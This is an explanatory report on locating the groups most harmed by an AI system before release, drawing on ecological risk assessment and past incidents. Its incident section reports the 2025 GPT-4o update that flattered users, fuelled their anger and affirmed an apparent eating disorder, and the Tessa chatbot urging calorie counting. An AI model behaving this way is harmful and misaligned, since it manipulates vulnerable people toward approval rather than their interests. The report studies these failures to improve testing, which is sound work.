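# Finding the most vulnerable downstream party before deploying an AI system

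## How a good average can hide a badly harmed group

Before a company or public agency releases an AI system, it usually runs the system on a set of test cases and summarizes the results as one number, such as the share of correct answers or the mean rating from trial users. A score computed over all test cases together is called an average-case metric. Developers rely heavily on these metrics, which are useful for comparing two versions of a system. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular leaderboard that ranks speech recognition systems by a single error rate, averaged over dozens of unrelated benchmarks. Developers use the ranking to guide their work even though it may not reflect any real use of the technology.

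Harm can be spread much less evenly than an average suggests. A system that gives good answers to 98 people in 100 may be giving terrible ones to the same small group every time, and that group may be the least able to cope with them. The average is the same whether the bad answers fall on that group or on people at random. Finding the group before release takes separate work, which starts with deciding who could be in it.

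### Who is downstream

A downstream party is any person, group, institution or software system affected by a model's outputs, whether or not it uses the model. Some downstream parties are small groups of people. For example, a transcription system may garble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The harmed party can also be an institution. Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, quotes an example from Britain's Department for Business and Trade. Someone asks Google what it costs to set up a charity, and an AI-written overview answers £40 by post or £13 online. The real fee for incorporating a company has been £124 by post or £100 online since February 2026. Companies House, the agency that registers companies, had published the right figures and had no part in the overview, but applicants will contact it expecting the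 wrong fee.

Software can be downstream too. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes how some employers feed machine transcripts of video interviews into a second program that scores the candidates. Software doesn't suffer, so harm to it means that it fails or passes the error along, in this case to an applicant who may never see the transcript.

The words "whether or not it uses the model itself" matter because ratings, complaints and usage logs mostly come from users. A developer who relies on these sources will hear little from Companies House or the rejected applicant.

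### Exposure, sensitivity and capacity to recover

People who assess environmental risks have had to define "vulnerable" more precisely than in ordinary speech. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a system's vulnerability as a function of the climate change it is exposed to, its sensitivity, and its adaptive capacity, meaning its ability to limit the damage or cope with it.

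Ecologists studying polluted soil reached a similar conclusion. *Ecological vulnerability analysis of food chains and ecotopes* (De Lange, Van der Pol and Faber, 2007) ranked 144 species found in the Netherlands, from dragonflies to the red fox, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking used each species' traits to judge how much of a contaminant would reach it, how badly the contaminant would affect it, and how well its population would recover. Sensitivity, which laboratory toxicity tests measure, was only one part of the ranking. According to a later review, *Ecological vulnerability in risk assessment* (De Lange, Sala and colleagues, 2010), assessors judge a chemical in general by comparing an indicator of its effects with an indicator of exposure, but to judge the risk to a specific ecosystem, they need to know what lives there. An AI benchmark score resembles the general judgement, and assessing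 a specific deployment likewise requires knowing who it would affect.

For AI systems the terms come out as follows.

- **Exposure** is how often, and by what route, a model's outputs reach a party.
- **Sensitivity** is how much harm a given output or error does to a party once it arrives.
- **Capacity to recover** is a party's ability to notice, contest, absorb or repair the harm.
- **Vulnerability** is the combination of high exposure, high sensitivity and low capacity to recover.

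Climate scientists have since separated exposure from vulnerability. *AR6 SYR Annex I*, the glossary of the IPCC's sixth assessment, includes sensitivity and lack of capacity to cope under vulnerability and gives exposure its own entry. The older wording, which included exposure, suits a search before release better because the developer has to ask early on whether the outputs reach a party at all.

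A party can rank high on one of these and low on another. The *Scientific Opinion addressing the state of the science on risk assessment* explains that assessors count insects that lay a few hundred eggs a season as less vulnerable because, even if a pesticide kills a great many of them, the survivors can rebuild the population within a year. Species that are sensitive as individuals are not necessarily the most sensitive as populations, according to *Integrating population-level effects into the regulatory assessment of endocrine disrupting substances* (2025).

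Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, studied the 37.1 million US workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning that AI could help with many of their tasks. They used savings, age, transferable skills and the density of local employment to estimate how well these workers could cope with losing their jobs. About 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, but 6.1 million, about one in six, were in occupations in the bottom quarter. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first group includes software developers and the second includes office clerks, and that about 86 per cent of the second group are women. A ranking by exposure alone would have placed developers and clerks close together.

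In that study, high exposure fortunately tended to go with high capacity to adapt, but this is not always the case. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested three leading language models of the time and found that they gave wrong and untruthful answers more often to users with weaker English, less education or origins outside the United States. Some of those users are presumably also the least able to spot or challenge a bad answer.

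The definitions make combining the three components look more settled than it is. *Combined and Interactive Effects of Global Climate Change and Toxicants* describes a framework that multiplies them, so a highly sensitive species that never encounters the chemical scores zero. That seems right for exposure, but multiplying requires numbers, and nobody has them for most downstream parties of an AI system. Even the IPCC concluded that no single metric could support a ranking of the key vulnerabilities to climate change. For now, the three components work best as questions to ask about each party, followed by a rough ranking that a colleague can challenge.

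The ecological comparison also fails on recovery. As *The Recolonization Concentration Concept* sets out, regulators can tolerate some pollution where they expect a community of species to recover. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the population, since new insects replace the dead ones. For people, recovery has to mean that those who were harmed recover, because a person who loses their home after bad advice gets nothing back when somebody else moves into the area.

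### An invented example: the benefits assistant

Suppose a city launches an online assistant that answers residents' questions about welfare payments. The city and all its numbers are invented, but the idea is fairly ordinary. The United States government opened a chatbot for federal information on 29 September 2026, The Straits Times reported in *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

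The benefits assistant has 200,000 users a year, and 2.00 per cent of them lose a payment because of its advice. About 
1,000 users, or 0.5 per cent, apply through a legal guardian, someone with the legal authority to act for them. In this group, 40 per cent lose a payment.

| Invented case | Users a year | Lose a payment | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply through a guardian | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
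| Everyone else | 199,000 | 3,600 | 1.81% |
| All users | 200,000 | 4,000 | 2.00% |

Without the guardian group, the rate is 3,600 divided by 199,000, or 1.81 per cent. Including that group, which has a 40 per cent harm rate, raises the overall rate by only 0.19 percentage points, a difference that a manager watching a dashboard could easily mistake for noise.

If a group makes up a share *p* of users and has harm rate *g*, and everyone else has harm rate *r*, then including the group shifts the average by *p* × (*g* − *r*). Here that is 0.005 × (40 − 1.81), or the 0.19 points. Because *p* is small, the group's harm rate has little effect on the average. If all 1,000 people in the group had lost a payment, the average would still have been only 2.30 per cent. Yet a person applying through a guardian is about 22 times as likely to lose a payment as anyone else, and the group bears a tenth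 of all the harm.

The same group shows why exposure alone is a poor guide to vulnerability. A welfare adviser might consult the assistant thirty times a day, but she knows the rules, catches many of the errors and loses no income when she misses one. The person with a guardian may depend on a single answer all year, and might need the payment for rent. Because the guardian typed the question, the person never saw the advice and has no reason to suspect it was wrong.

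### Three reasons an average misses harm

**The group is small.** This is the guardian case, and real systems have groups far smaller than 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in about 0.01 per cent of messages. If the model had failed on all of those, an average over all messages would have dropped by about 0.01 percentage points.

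OpenAI therefore does not rely on ordinary usage data alone. It also tests its models on difficult conversations, chosen because they are likely to draw out bad responses. On more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for the previous version. Because the cases were deliberately hard, these percentages are a poor guide to how often ordinary users got a bad response. But they do show that a widely used model can have a large weakness that would barely affect an overall score.

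**The group is absent from the test data.** A small group shifts the average slightly, but a missing one cannot affect it. If the invented city tested its assistant only on questions from people applying for themselves, it would measure 1.81 per cent even if guardians' clients lost every payment they were due. Speech recognition provides a real example. People who stutter repeat sounds, stretch them or get stuck on them. Teleki and colleagues point out that these features are often missing from the datasets developers use for training and testing, partly because transcribers write down only what a speaker meant to say.

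**The metric does not record the harm.** The score can look fine even when the data includes many people from the harmed group. The standard score for speech recognition is word error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. It is a poor measure of invented text, which Koenecke and colleagues looked for in transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper. In April and May 2023 they ran 13,140 short clips through the system twice, some from speakers with aphasia and some from a control group. They then checked by hand the clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more text than the speaker had uttered. Whisper had invented text in 1.7 per cent of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of those from the control group.

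That gap is modest. The content of the inventions is more worrying, because 38 per cent of the transcripts with inventions included violence, made-up facts about people or places, or false claims of authority. In one, Whisper followed a speaker's remark about an umbrella with an invented story of a man killing people. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "violins", but can't tell that the killing is fictitious, yet the two kinds of error can produce similar word error rates. Whisper improved later that year, and by December only 12 of the 187 problem clips still triggered inventions. The rates above are therefore out of date, but word error rate can still hide the difference between a harmless error and a dangerous one.

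The invented city could make the same mistake by asking users to rate each chat as it ends. A fluent but wrong answer would get a good rating because the payment wouldn't stop until weeks later.

The repair depends on which of the three is at fault. Adding 500 guardian cases to the test set fixes the first two but does nothing about the third if the score is still a satisfaction rating.

The obvious way to keep an average from hiding harm to a small group is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a metric separately for each group. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) calls aggregate metrics structurally incapable of ensuring fairness without it. But evaluators have to choose the groups, and *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) notes that the number of groups grows exponentially as traits are combined. Ten yes-or-no traits give 1,024 combinations. The familiar categories may also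 be the wrong ones. In a test of a clinical model that predicts an enlarged heart, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports an accuracy gap of 0.26 for one group found by an automated search. The gap was 0.03 for Black patients, who had the largest overall disparity among the groups named in the records.

A better model may not close the gap between groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that groups differ in how predictable their cases are, so even a model that does as well as possible for every group will generally not do equally well for all of them. But the 400 people in the invented city have lost a payment whether or not a better model was possible.

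### Borrowed methods and the order of work

Other fields have been looking for small groups that are badly harmed for much longer than AI developers have. Ecotoxicology studies how toxic substances affect living things in the environment. One of its tools is the species sensitivity distribution, a statistical curve fitted to the doses at which different species are harmed. Pharmacogenomics studies how people's genes alter their response to drugs, including why a dose that most patients tolerate can badly injure a few. Accessibility research studies how disabled people use technology and where its design excludes them.

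The work goes roughly in this order. The developer maps who receives the outputs, lists the parties worth testing, and measures the harm to each. The developer then searches the data for groups missing from the list. One way is to estimate the worst-case subpopulation loss, which is the highest average loss over all subpopulations above a chosen size. People from the groups at risk then try the system, and finally someone decides whether to release it.

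## Mapping who receives the outputs, including recipients nobody planned for

A map of recipients lists everyone and everything that a model's outputs reach, and the route to each. The first recipient is usually easy to identify, such as the person who types a question and reads the answer, or the employee whose screen shows a score. Later recipients are harder to identify because people reuse what they receive. A nurse pastes an AI summary into a patient's record, and another hospital reads the record a year later. A charity turns a chatbot's answer into a leaflet and cuts the caveat to save space. Whoever picks up the leaflet receives an altered version of the model's output, probably without knowing that a model wrote any of it.

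Other software can also use a model's outputs without the developer's knowledge. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called such programs undeclared consumers. For example, a model writes its predictions to a file that other teams can open, and an engineer on another team builds a program that reads it. When the developer later changes the model, even for the better, the other program may break or start making bad decisions without either team knowing why. Sculley and colleagues warned that undeclared consumers are hard to detect unless the system restricts access from the start.

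Ecotoxicologists have long studied substances that travel by unplanned routes and change on the way. They have traced two cases in enough detail to follow each step.

### The cattle drug that killed vultures

From the 1990s, people in South Asia gave the anti-inflammatory painkiller diclofenac to sick and injured cattle and buffalo. Some of the animals died soon after treatment, and their owners left the carcasses in the open, where vultures ate them. The drug causes kidney failure in vultures of the genus *Gyps* and kills them within days.

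By 2007, India's oriental white-backed vultures had fallen to 0.1 per cent of their numbers in the early 1990s, according to *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed* (Prakash, Bishwakarma and colleagues, 2012). Two other species, counted together, had fallen to 3.2 per cent.

In *Rate of Decline of the Oriental White-Backed Vulture Population in India*, Green, Taggart and colleagues (2007) tested whether diclofenac could explain the vultures' collapse. They analysed 1,848 liver samples from dead livestock and found measurable diclofenac in 10 per cent. The average concentration across all the edible parts of a carcass was 38 per cent of that in the liver. From these concentrations and the size of a vulture's meal, they calculated the dose a bird would swallow, then used experiments on captive vultures to estimate the share of birds that dose would kill. A population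 model converted deaths per meal into a yearly decline of 80 to 99 per cent, compared with the 48 per cent a year found in road counts. The estimate was imprecise and did not differ significantly from the road counts, but the contamination was clearly enough to cause the collapse on its own.

Prakash and colleagues report an earlier estimate by Green and others that fewer than 0.8 per cent of carcasses needed to contain a lethal dose to cause the declines. Such a small share could be enough because the risk builds up over many meals. A vulture that eats every three days has about 122 meals a year. If 0.8 per cent of them were lethal, its chance of surviving the year's meals would be 0.992 to the power of 122, or about 38 per cent.

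The more often a party receives a model's outputs, the more likely it is to receive a serious error. If one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error, and the errors are independent, an office that acts on 3,000 answers has about a 95 per cent chance of acting on at least one bad answer. A map of recipients therefore needs to record how often outputs reach each party.

India's drug regulator ordered the withdrawal of manufacturing licences for veterinary diclofenac in May 2006. In *Effectiveness of Action in India to Reduce Exposure of Gyps Vultures*, Cuthbert, Taggart and colleagues (2011) estimated that 10.8 per cent of carcasses contained the drug before the ban and 10.7 per cent soon after it. The share fell to 6.5 per cent over the following two years or so, but they still expected the white-backed vulture to decline by about 18 per cent a year at that level. A developer who tries to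 stop a system's outputs from reaching certain people, for example by telling staff to stop pasting a chatbot's answers into letters, should likewise check whether any still reach them.

With few vultures left to clear the carcasses, feral dogs had more to eat and their numbers grew. This contributed to a resurgence of rabies and to human deaths, according to *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, 2026), a review of seven decades of chemical harm to wildlife. Some of the people who died may never have been near a treated cow.

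The drug's safety assessment didn't cover how the drug could get from treated cattle to vultures. Farmers presumably knew that vultures ate dead cattle, and vets knew which cattle they had treated, but it seems nobody had connected the two facts.

### The tyre additive and the coho salmon

For decades, coho salmon returning to spawn in the urban streams of the US Pacific Northwest had been dying after heavy rain. At some sites, 40 to 90 per cent of returning salmon may die before spawning, according to Popular Science's *Salmon are dying off and your car tires might be to blame*. Tian (2021), in *A ubiquitous tire rubber-derived chemical induces acute mortality in coho salmon*, identified the cause as 6PPD-quinone.

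Manufacturers add 6PPD to tyres to protect the rubber from ozone and oxygen. The chemical reacts with ozone to form 6PPD-quinone. As tyres wear, they shed particles containing both chemicals, and rain washes these off the road into streams. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Environmental Occurrence, Influencing Factors, and Toxic Effects of 6PPD-Q* that half of the 6PPD in water breaks down within 5 to 64 hours, whereas half of the 6PPD-quinone remains after about two weeks. The altered product outlasts the original, as a printed leaflet can outlast the web page it came from.

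A safety test on the additive 6PPD alone would have missed the danger, even if it had used coho. ITRC's *Summary of acute aquatic toxicity data for 6PPD and 6PPD-q* (2024) lists the concentration that kills half the coho in a test as 251,000 nanograms per litre for 6PPD and between 41 and 95 nanograms per litre for the quinone.

Testing the quinone on the wrong fish would also have missed the danger. ITRC lists an experiment that put the lethal concentration at 80 nanograms per litre for coho and 82,100 for Chinook salmon, about a thousand times higher. Zebrafish, which laboratories use routinely, tolerated even more in one test. A species' sensitivity is hard to predict even from its close relatives. *Treading Water* found that liquid from tyre particles killed adult coho at concentrations that left the closely related chum salmon apparently unharmed. Foldvik, Kryuchkov and colleagues (2022),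 in *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone on Atlantic Salmon*, saw no deaths among young Atlantic salmon and brown trout at up to 12,160 nanograms per litre. They concluded that researchers will have to test one species at a time until the reason the quinone kills only some species is known.

So the assessment of 6PPD left out a transformation product and a species. The product was probably easier to foresee, because the additive is meant to react with ozone and somebody could have asked what it became afterwards. Singling out coho seems much harder. A map can show that salmon live downstream of a road, but finding out which salmon will die takes a test. A map of an AI system's recipients has the same limit.

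### Long delays, and the victims people notice

Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci set these two cases beside two older ones.

| Chemical | Species harmed | First signs | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT and related pesticides | Peregrine falcons and other birds | Late 1940s | US ended most farm uses of DDT in 1972; many bans on the others followed in the late 1970s and 1980s |
| Tributyltin, used in ship paint | Sea snails and oysters | About 1970 | France, 1982; worldwide, 2003 to 2008 |
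| Diclofenac | Vultures | 1990s | India, Nepal and Pakistan, 2006; Bangladesh, 2010 |
| 6PPD-quinone | Coho salmon | Decades before the cause was known | No ban on 6PPD in the US or the EU by May 2026 |

The testing rules at the time predicted none of the four, and the reviewers doubt that even today's best practice would. A typical assessment may be based on one species of fish, one invertebrate and one plant.

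The delays came at different stages. With diclofenac, researchers took about a decade to find the cause, and India acted two years later. It probably helped that vets could switch to meloxicam, a similar drug that does not poison vultures. With 6PPD-quinone, the delay has continued after the cause was found. Three Native American tribes petitioned the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in August 2023 to prohibit 6PPD in tyres, and the agency granted the petition that November. EPA's *Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on 6PPD and Its Transformation Product, 6PPD-quinone* explains that this committed the agency only to gathering information towards a possible rule. An AI developer can act much faster than a regulator, but only after learning that something is wrong.

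Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci argue that people usually learn of such harm when it is severe, widespread and falls on species that are visible or valued. Dead vultures and salmon attract attention, but most species don't even have a scientific name, and a local population of one of them could vanish without anyone knowing. They therefore reject the inference that chemicals with no recorded victims are mostly harmless. They can't show how much harm has gone unseen, and four famous cases are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens. But they seem right that a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety when nobody is looking.

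Zhang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Rethinking Research Upsurge of 6PPD-Quinone*, point out that nobody has found 6PPD-quinone killing any species other than coho salmon in the wild, and they take this as a sign of how selective the poison is. Laboratory tests partly support them, since coho are the most sensitive fish tested so far. But brook trout die in the laboratory at a few hundred nanograms per litre, a concentration that Yin and colleagues report from several rivers. Trout deaths in the wild may have gone unnoticed, because a few dead fish in a muddy stream are easier to overlook than a failed salmon run.

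Influence matters as well as visibility. France was the first country to restrict tributyltin, mainly to protect its oyster industry. The sea snails it harmed had no industry to defend them. Similarly, a developer who waits for complaints about an AI system will hear from large customers, journalists and people with a following online before hearing from someone with little influence, such as a person whose guardian handles their paperwork.

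### Drawing the map

The two cases suggest a procedure. None of it needs special tools, though it does require talking to people outside the development team.

1. List every point where outputs leave the system. These include the chat window, emails, exported files, databases, logs and any interface through which other software can request an answer.
2. For each exit, write down who or what reads the output first, and how often.
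3. Ask those recipients what they do with it. Do they act on it, file it or pass it on? If they pass it on, who gets it?
4. Ask what the output has turned into by the time the next party receives it. It may now be a summary, a translation, a score or a tick in a box. Has it lost its date, its caveats or any sign that a model produced it? If the developer corrects the original, will the correction reach the copy?
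5. Ask what an error would do to each party, whether that party could recognize it, and whom they would tell.
6. Go back to step 3 for every new recipient.

A busy team is most likely to skip step 4, but that is the step that would have revealed the tyre additive. The statement "you may qualify if your savings are below the limit" is harmless enough in a chat window. Once somebody shortens it to "qualifies", it is a different output, and testing the original wording provides little evidence about the shortened version.

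It also helps to work backwards from those who could be harmed. An assessor who starts from the vet could easily stop at the cow, but asking what the vulture eats leads directly to the carcass. For an AI system, this means listing the people who would suffer most from a wrong decision in its field, then asking what information the decision depends on and where that information comes from. Many of these people will have no connection with the system, but finding that out takes little effort.

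Junior staff often know best where the outputs go. A clerk may know that everyone copies the answers into a spreadsheet because the official form is slow, but a system diagram shows only the connections that engineers intended. To find software that uses the outputs without having been declared, the developer can give each program its own access credentials, refuse requests that carry none, and check the access records for readers nobody recognizes. Administrators also sometimes announce a short outage and see who complains, which is reasonable during a pilot but reckless once somebody's rent depends on the service.

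### The benefits assistant's map

In the city example, which is entirely invented, the team starts with a map that has one entry, "residents". After a week of interviews, the map looks like this:

| Party | How the output arrives | What it has become | Could they spot an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | In the chat window | The full answer | Sometimes, if they know the rules |
| People with guardians | Through the guardian, who asked the question | A completed form | Rarely, until a payment stops |
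| Caseworkers | In the chat window, while handling a claim | The full answer, which they paste into the case file | Usually, when they have time to check |
| Legal-aid office | From clients who have lost a payment | A printout, or a refusal letter that doesn't mention the assistant | Often, but after the harm |
| Payment software | From the case file, overnight | A code such as "documents missing" | No |

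The payment software is the undeclared consumer. The assistant's developers did not know about it, and its supplier does not know the assistant exists. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant which documents a claim still needs, and the assistant wrongly lists a bank statement. The caseworker pastes the answer into the file and marks the claim "documents missing". That night the payment software reads that status and suspends the payment. The team finds out only because a caseworker mentions that payments sometimes stop the morning after she updates a file.

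The claimant never used the assistant, so the 2 per cent harm rate, which covers only users, leaves out her lost payment. Even a perfect breakdown of that rate by group would not include her.

The team finds the guardians by working backwards from a missed payment. They ask who it would hurt most and identify people who have no savings and can't easily telephone to sort it out. Some of these people have guardians, who turn out to be using the assistant. The team could also have found the guardians by asking the legal-aid office, which sees the same kind of refusal letter from one client after another. That office should have its own place on the map because more refusals would add to its work, and it can take only a limited number of cases.

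### What can be logged, and who can complain

An AI developer can trace its system's outputs more easily than ecologists can trace a chemical. Green and others had to collect livers from carcass dumps across India to learn how often vultures were exposed to the drug. The city can count how many answers went to caseworkers last month. It can also give each answer a reference number that stays with the text when somebody pastes it into a file, so that staff can find the copies if the answer proves wrong. Nobody can recall a chemical this way once it is in the water, and according to Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, many harbours remain heavily contaminated with tributyltin years after the worldwide ban.

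Logs usually cover only the developer's own system, so they don't record a guardian reading an answer aloud or a screenshot shared in a group chat. Records of who asked about which benefit are also sensitive, and a city that tried to trace every answer to its last reader would be building a file on its poorest residents. Counts by type of recipient, together with reference numbers on the answers, are enough for most purposes and don't require anyone's name.

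Unlike vultures, people can report harm, and this is probably the bigger advantage. But someone who never saw the assistant's answer, like the person with a guardian, is unlikely to connect a lost payment to it. Adding a question to every refusal letter about whether an AI tool was involved would help a little. Regular calls to the legal-aid office would probably help more, because its staff see problems that individual clients can't.

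AI is harder to map than chemicals in one respect. Ozone turns 6PPD into the same quinone every year, but office workers find new uses for a tool within weeks of getting it, so a map drawn in March may be wrong by June even if nobody made a mistake.

### When to stop

The outputs of a popular system eventually reach almost everyone, so the mapping has to stop somewhere. Chemical regulators face a much worse version of this problem. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci put the number of registered chemicals at about 350,000 and the number of living species at 5 to 11 million or more, and accept that assessors can examine only a tiny fraction of the combinations of chemicals and species. They recommend concentrating on the chemicals and routes most likely to do serious damage.

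The developer can reasonably stop following a branch when the next recipient will check the output against an independent source before acting on it, or when the worst plausible error would be minor and easy to undo. The developer should confirm that the checking happens, since a caseworker with eighty files may skip a check she is supposed to make. The developer can pause the mapping as a whole when several interviews in a row turn up no new recipients.

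The team shouldn't stop tracing a branch just because few outputs reach it. Fewer than one carcass in a hundred had to be lethal to destroy the vultures, and the guardian group makes up 0.5 per cent of the assistant's users. A rarely used branch that ends in somebody losing their home deserves more attention than a busy one that ends in a mild inconvenience. If the team can't find out where such a branch leads, it should mark the end as unknown so that whoever decides on release can see the gap. It should reopen the map when the assistant gains a new feature or connection, when another department starts using it, and when somebody who isn't on the map complains.

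## What past AI incidents show about who gets missed

A map of recipients can have dozens of entries, and it doesn't show which of them an error would hurt most. Past incidents in which an AI system contributed to harm provide some evidence. The useful questions about each incident are what the developer measured before release, why that measurement missed the people who were harmed, and what test would have found them.

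### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and reclaims it if they turn out not to qualify. From 2013 the tax administration used a risk model to score applications, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor and gave officials no reason for a high score. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the administration €2.75 million.

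A high score only led to a check, but parents found to have made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of their own contribution, could have to repay the whole year's allowance. Over several years, this often added up to tens of thousands of euros, which could ruin a family. Parents could appeal, but the highest court for such cases upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", December 2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned a month later. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, but by 2025 the authorities had recognized more than 40,000.

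Families also lost payments for reasons unrelated to the model. Officials stopped paying 232 families because they suspected the childminding agency the families used, so a fairer model would not have helped them. The National Ombudsman had already described these families' treatment in 2017.

Little is publicly known about what the administration measured before it introduced the model. The obvious measure for a fraud model is how many of the flagged applications contain errors, but a model can do well on that even if its flags lead to honest families being ruined over a missing receipt. Two tests would probably have shown the harm. Officials could have run the model on old applications and compared how often it flagged correct applications from Dutch and non-Dutch parents, and from richer and poorer parents. They could also have followed a few dozen flagged families to the end of the process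 and recorded what each had to repay and for what mistake. The second test seems more important because it would have exposed the repayment rule, which was largely why a false alarm could do these families so much harm. Testing the model alone would have missed much of that danger.

### The Tessa chatbot

The people most vulnerable to the chatbot Tessa were its own users. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered Tessa on its website to help prevent eating disorders. In May 2023, shortly after news that NEDA would close its telephone helpline, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories and aim to lose weight every week. NEDA took the chatbot down within a day or so.

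Tessa had better evidence behind it than most chatbots. In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list. Those who used it worried somewhat less about their weight and shape three and six months later.

But the trial tested a chatbot that gave answers its designers had written in advance. Cass, the company that hosted Tessa, later added generative AI, so visitors in 2023 were using a different system. The trial also tested prevention in women who did not yet have an eating disorder, while an eating disorders charity's website naturally attracts people who do.

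A doctor might give the same advice to an overweight patient, and a general panel of raters would probably have marked it as helpful. A simple, cheap test would have shown the harm. After every change to the software, people who know eating disorders well could have asked it about dieting, as Maxwell did.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

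The case is unusually informative because the company published what it had tested. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update went through four kinds of check:

- automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality
- safety tests, which mostly covered direct harm by malicious users but also included questions about suicide and health
- hands-on sessions with experienced staff
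- a trial with a small number of users, which compared the versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The automated test results were generally good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, even though its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It released the model on the strength of the test results and user feedback despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

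User approval had also helped cause the problem. Developers train models like GPT-4o partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings then helped decide whether the update was fit for release, although they are poor protection against a model that has learned to seek approval. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

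ChatGPT's flattery merely irritated most users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who tested the model by pretending to have an eating disorder and asking for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them. Someone who really was ill might have given that answer a thumbs-up.

OpenAI could have found this with a few hundred test conversations in which agreeing with the user would be dangerous. The user might believe that strangers are sending messages through the television, or have decided to stop taking essential medicine. A clinician would score whether the new version agreed more often than the old one, ignoring the user's rating. After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release based on testers' judgement, even when user trials look good.

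### How many people this could affect

Six months later, OpenAI published the estimates mentioned earlier of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of serious distress. The shares are tiny, but Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied them by ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users.

| Sign during a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
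| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI found that the categories overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice. The figures also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been ill or in despair without it, and some may have got useful help from it. In this report's terms, the people counted have high exposure and probably high sensitivity.

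The numbers are also less certain than they look. OpenAI uses software to spot these conversations, and accepts some false alarms to catch more of the real cases. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms a week, which is most of the 560,000. Missed cases would make the true figure higher. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to such users agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The estimates date from October 2025, so they describe an older product and a smaller audience than today's.

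Even if these estimates are far off, the implication for testing is the same. In a hypothetical trial of 10,000 randomly chosen users, about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the new version seriously harmed all seven, the average rating would hardly move, and it might even go up.

### Lawsuits over minors, suicide and delusions

Families and former users have since sued over what they say chatbots did to people like these. Nearly everything in the cases against OpenAI is still allegation.

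In February 2026 a court in San Francisco grouped twelve lawsuits over ChatGPT so that one judge could handle them. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December. The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the stricter rules of product liability would not apply.

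State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not.

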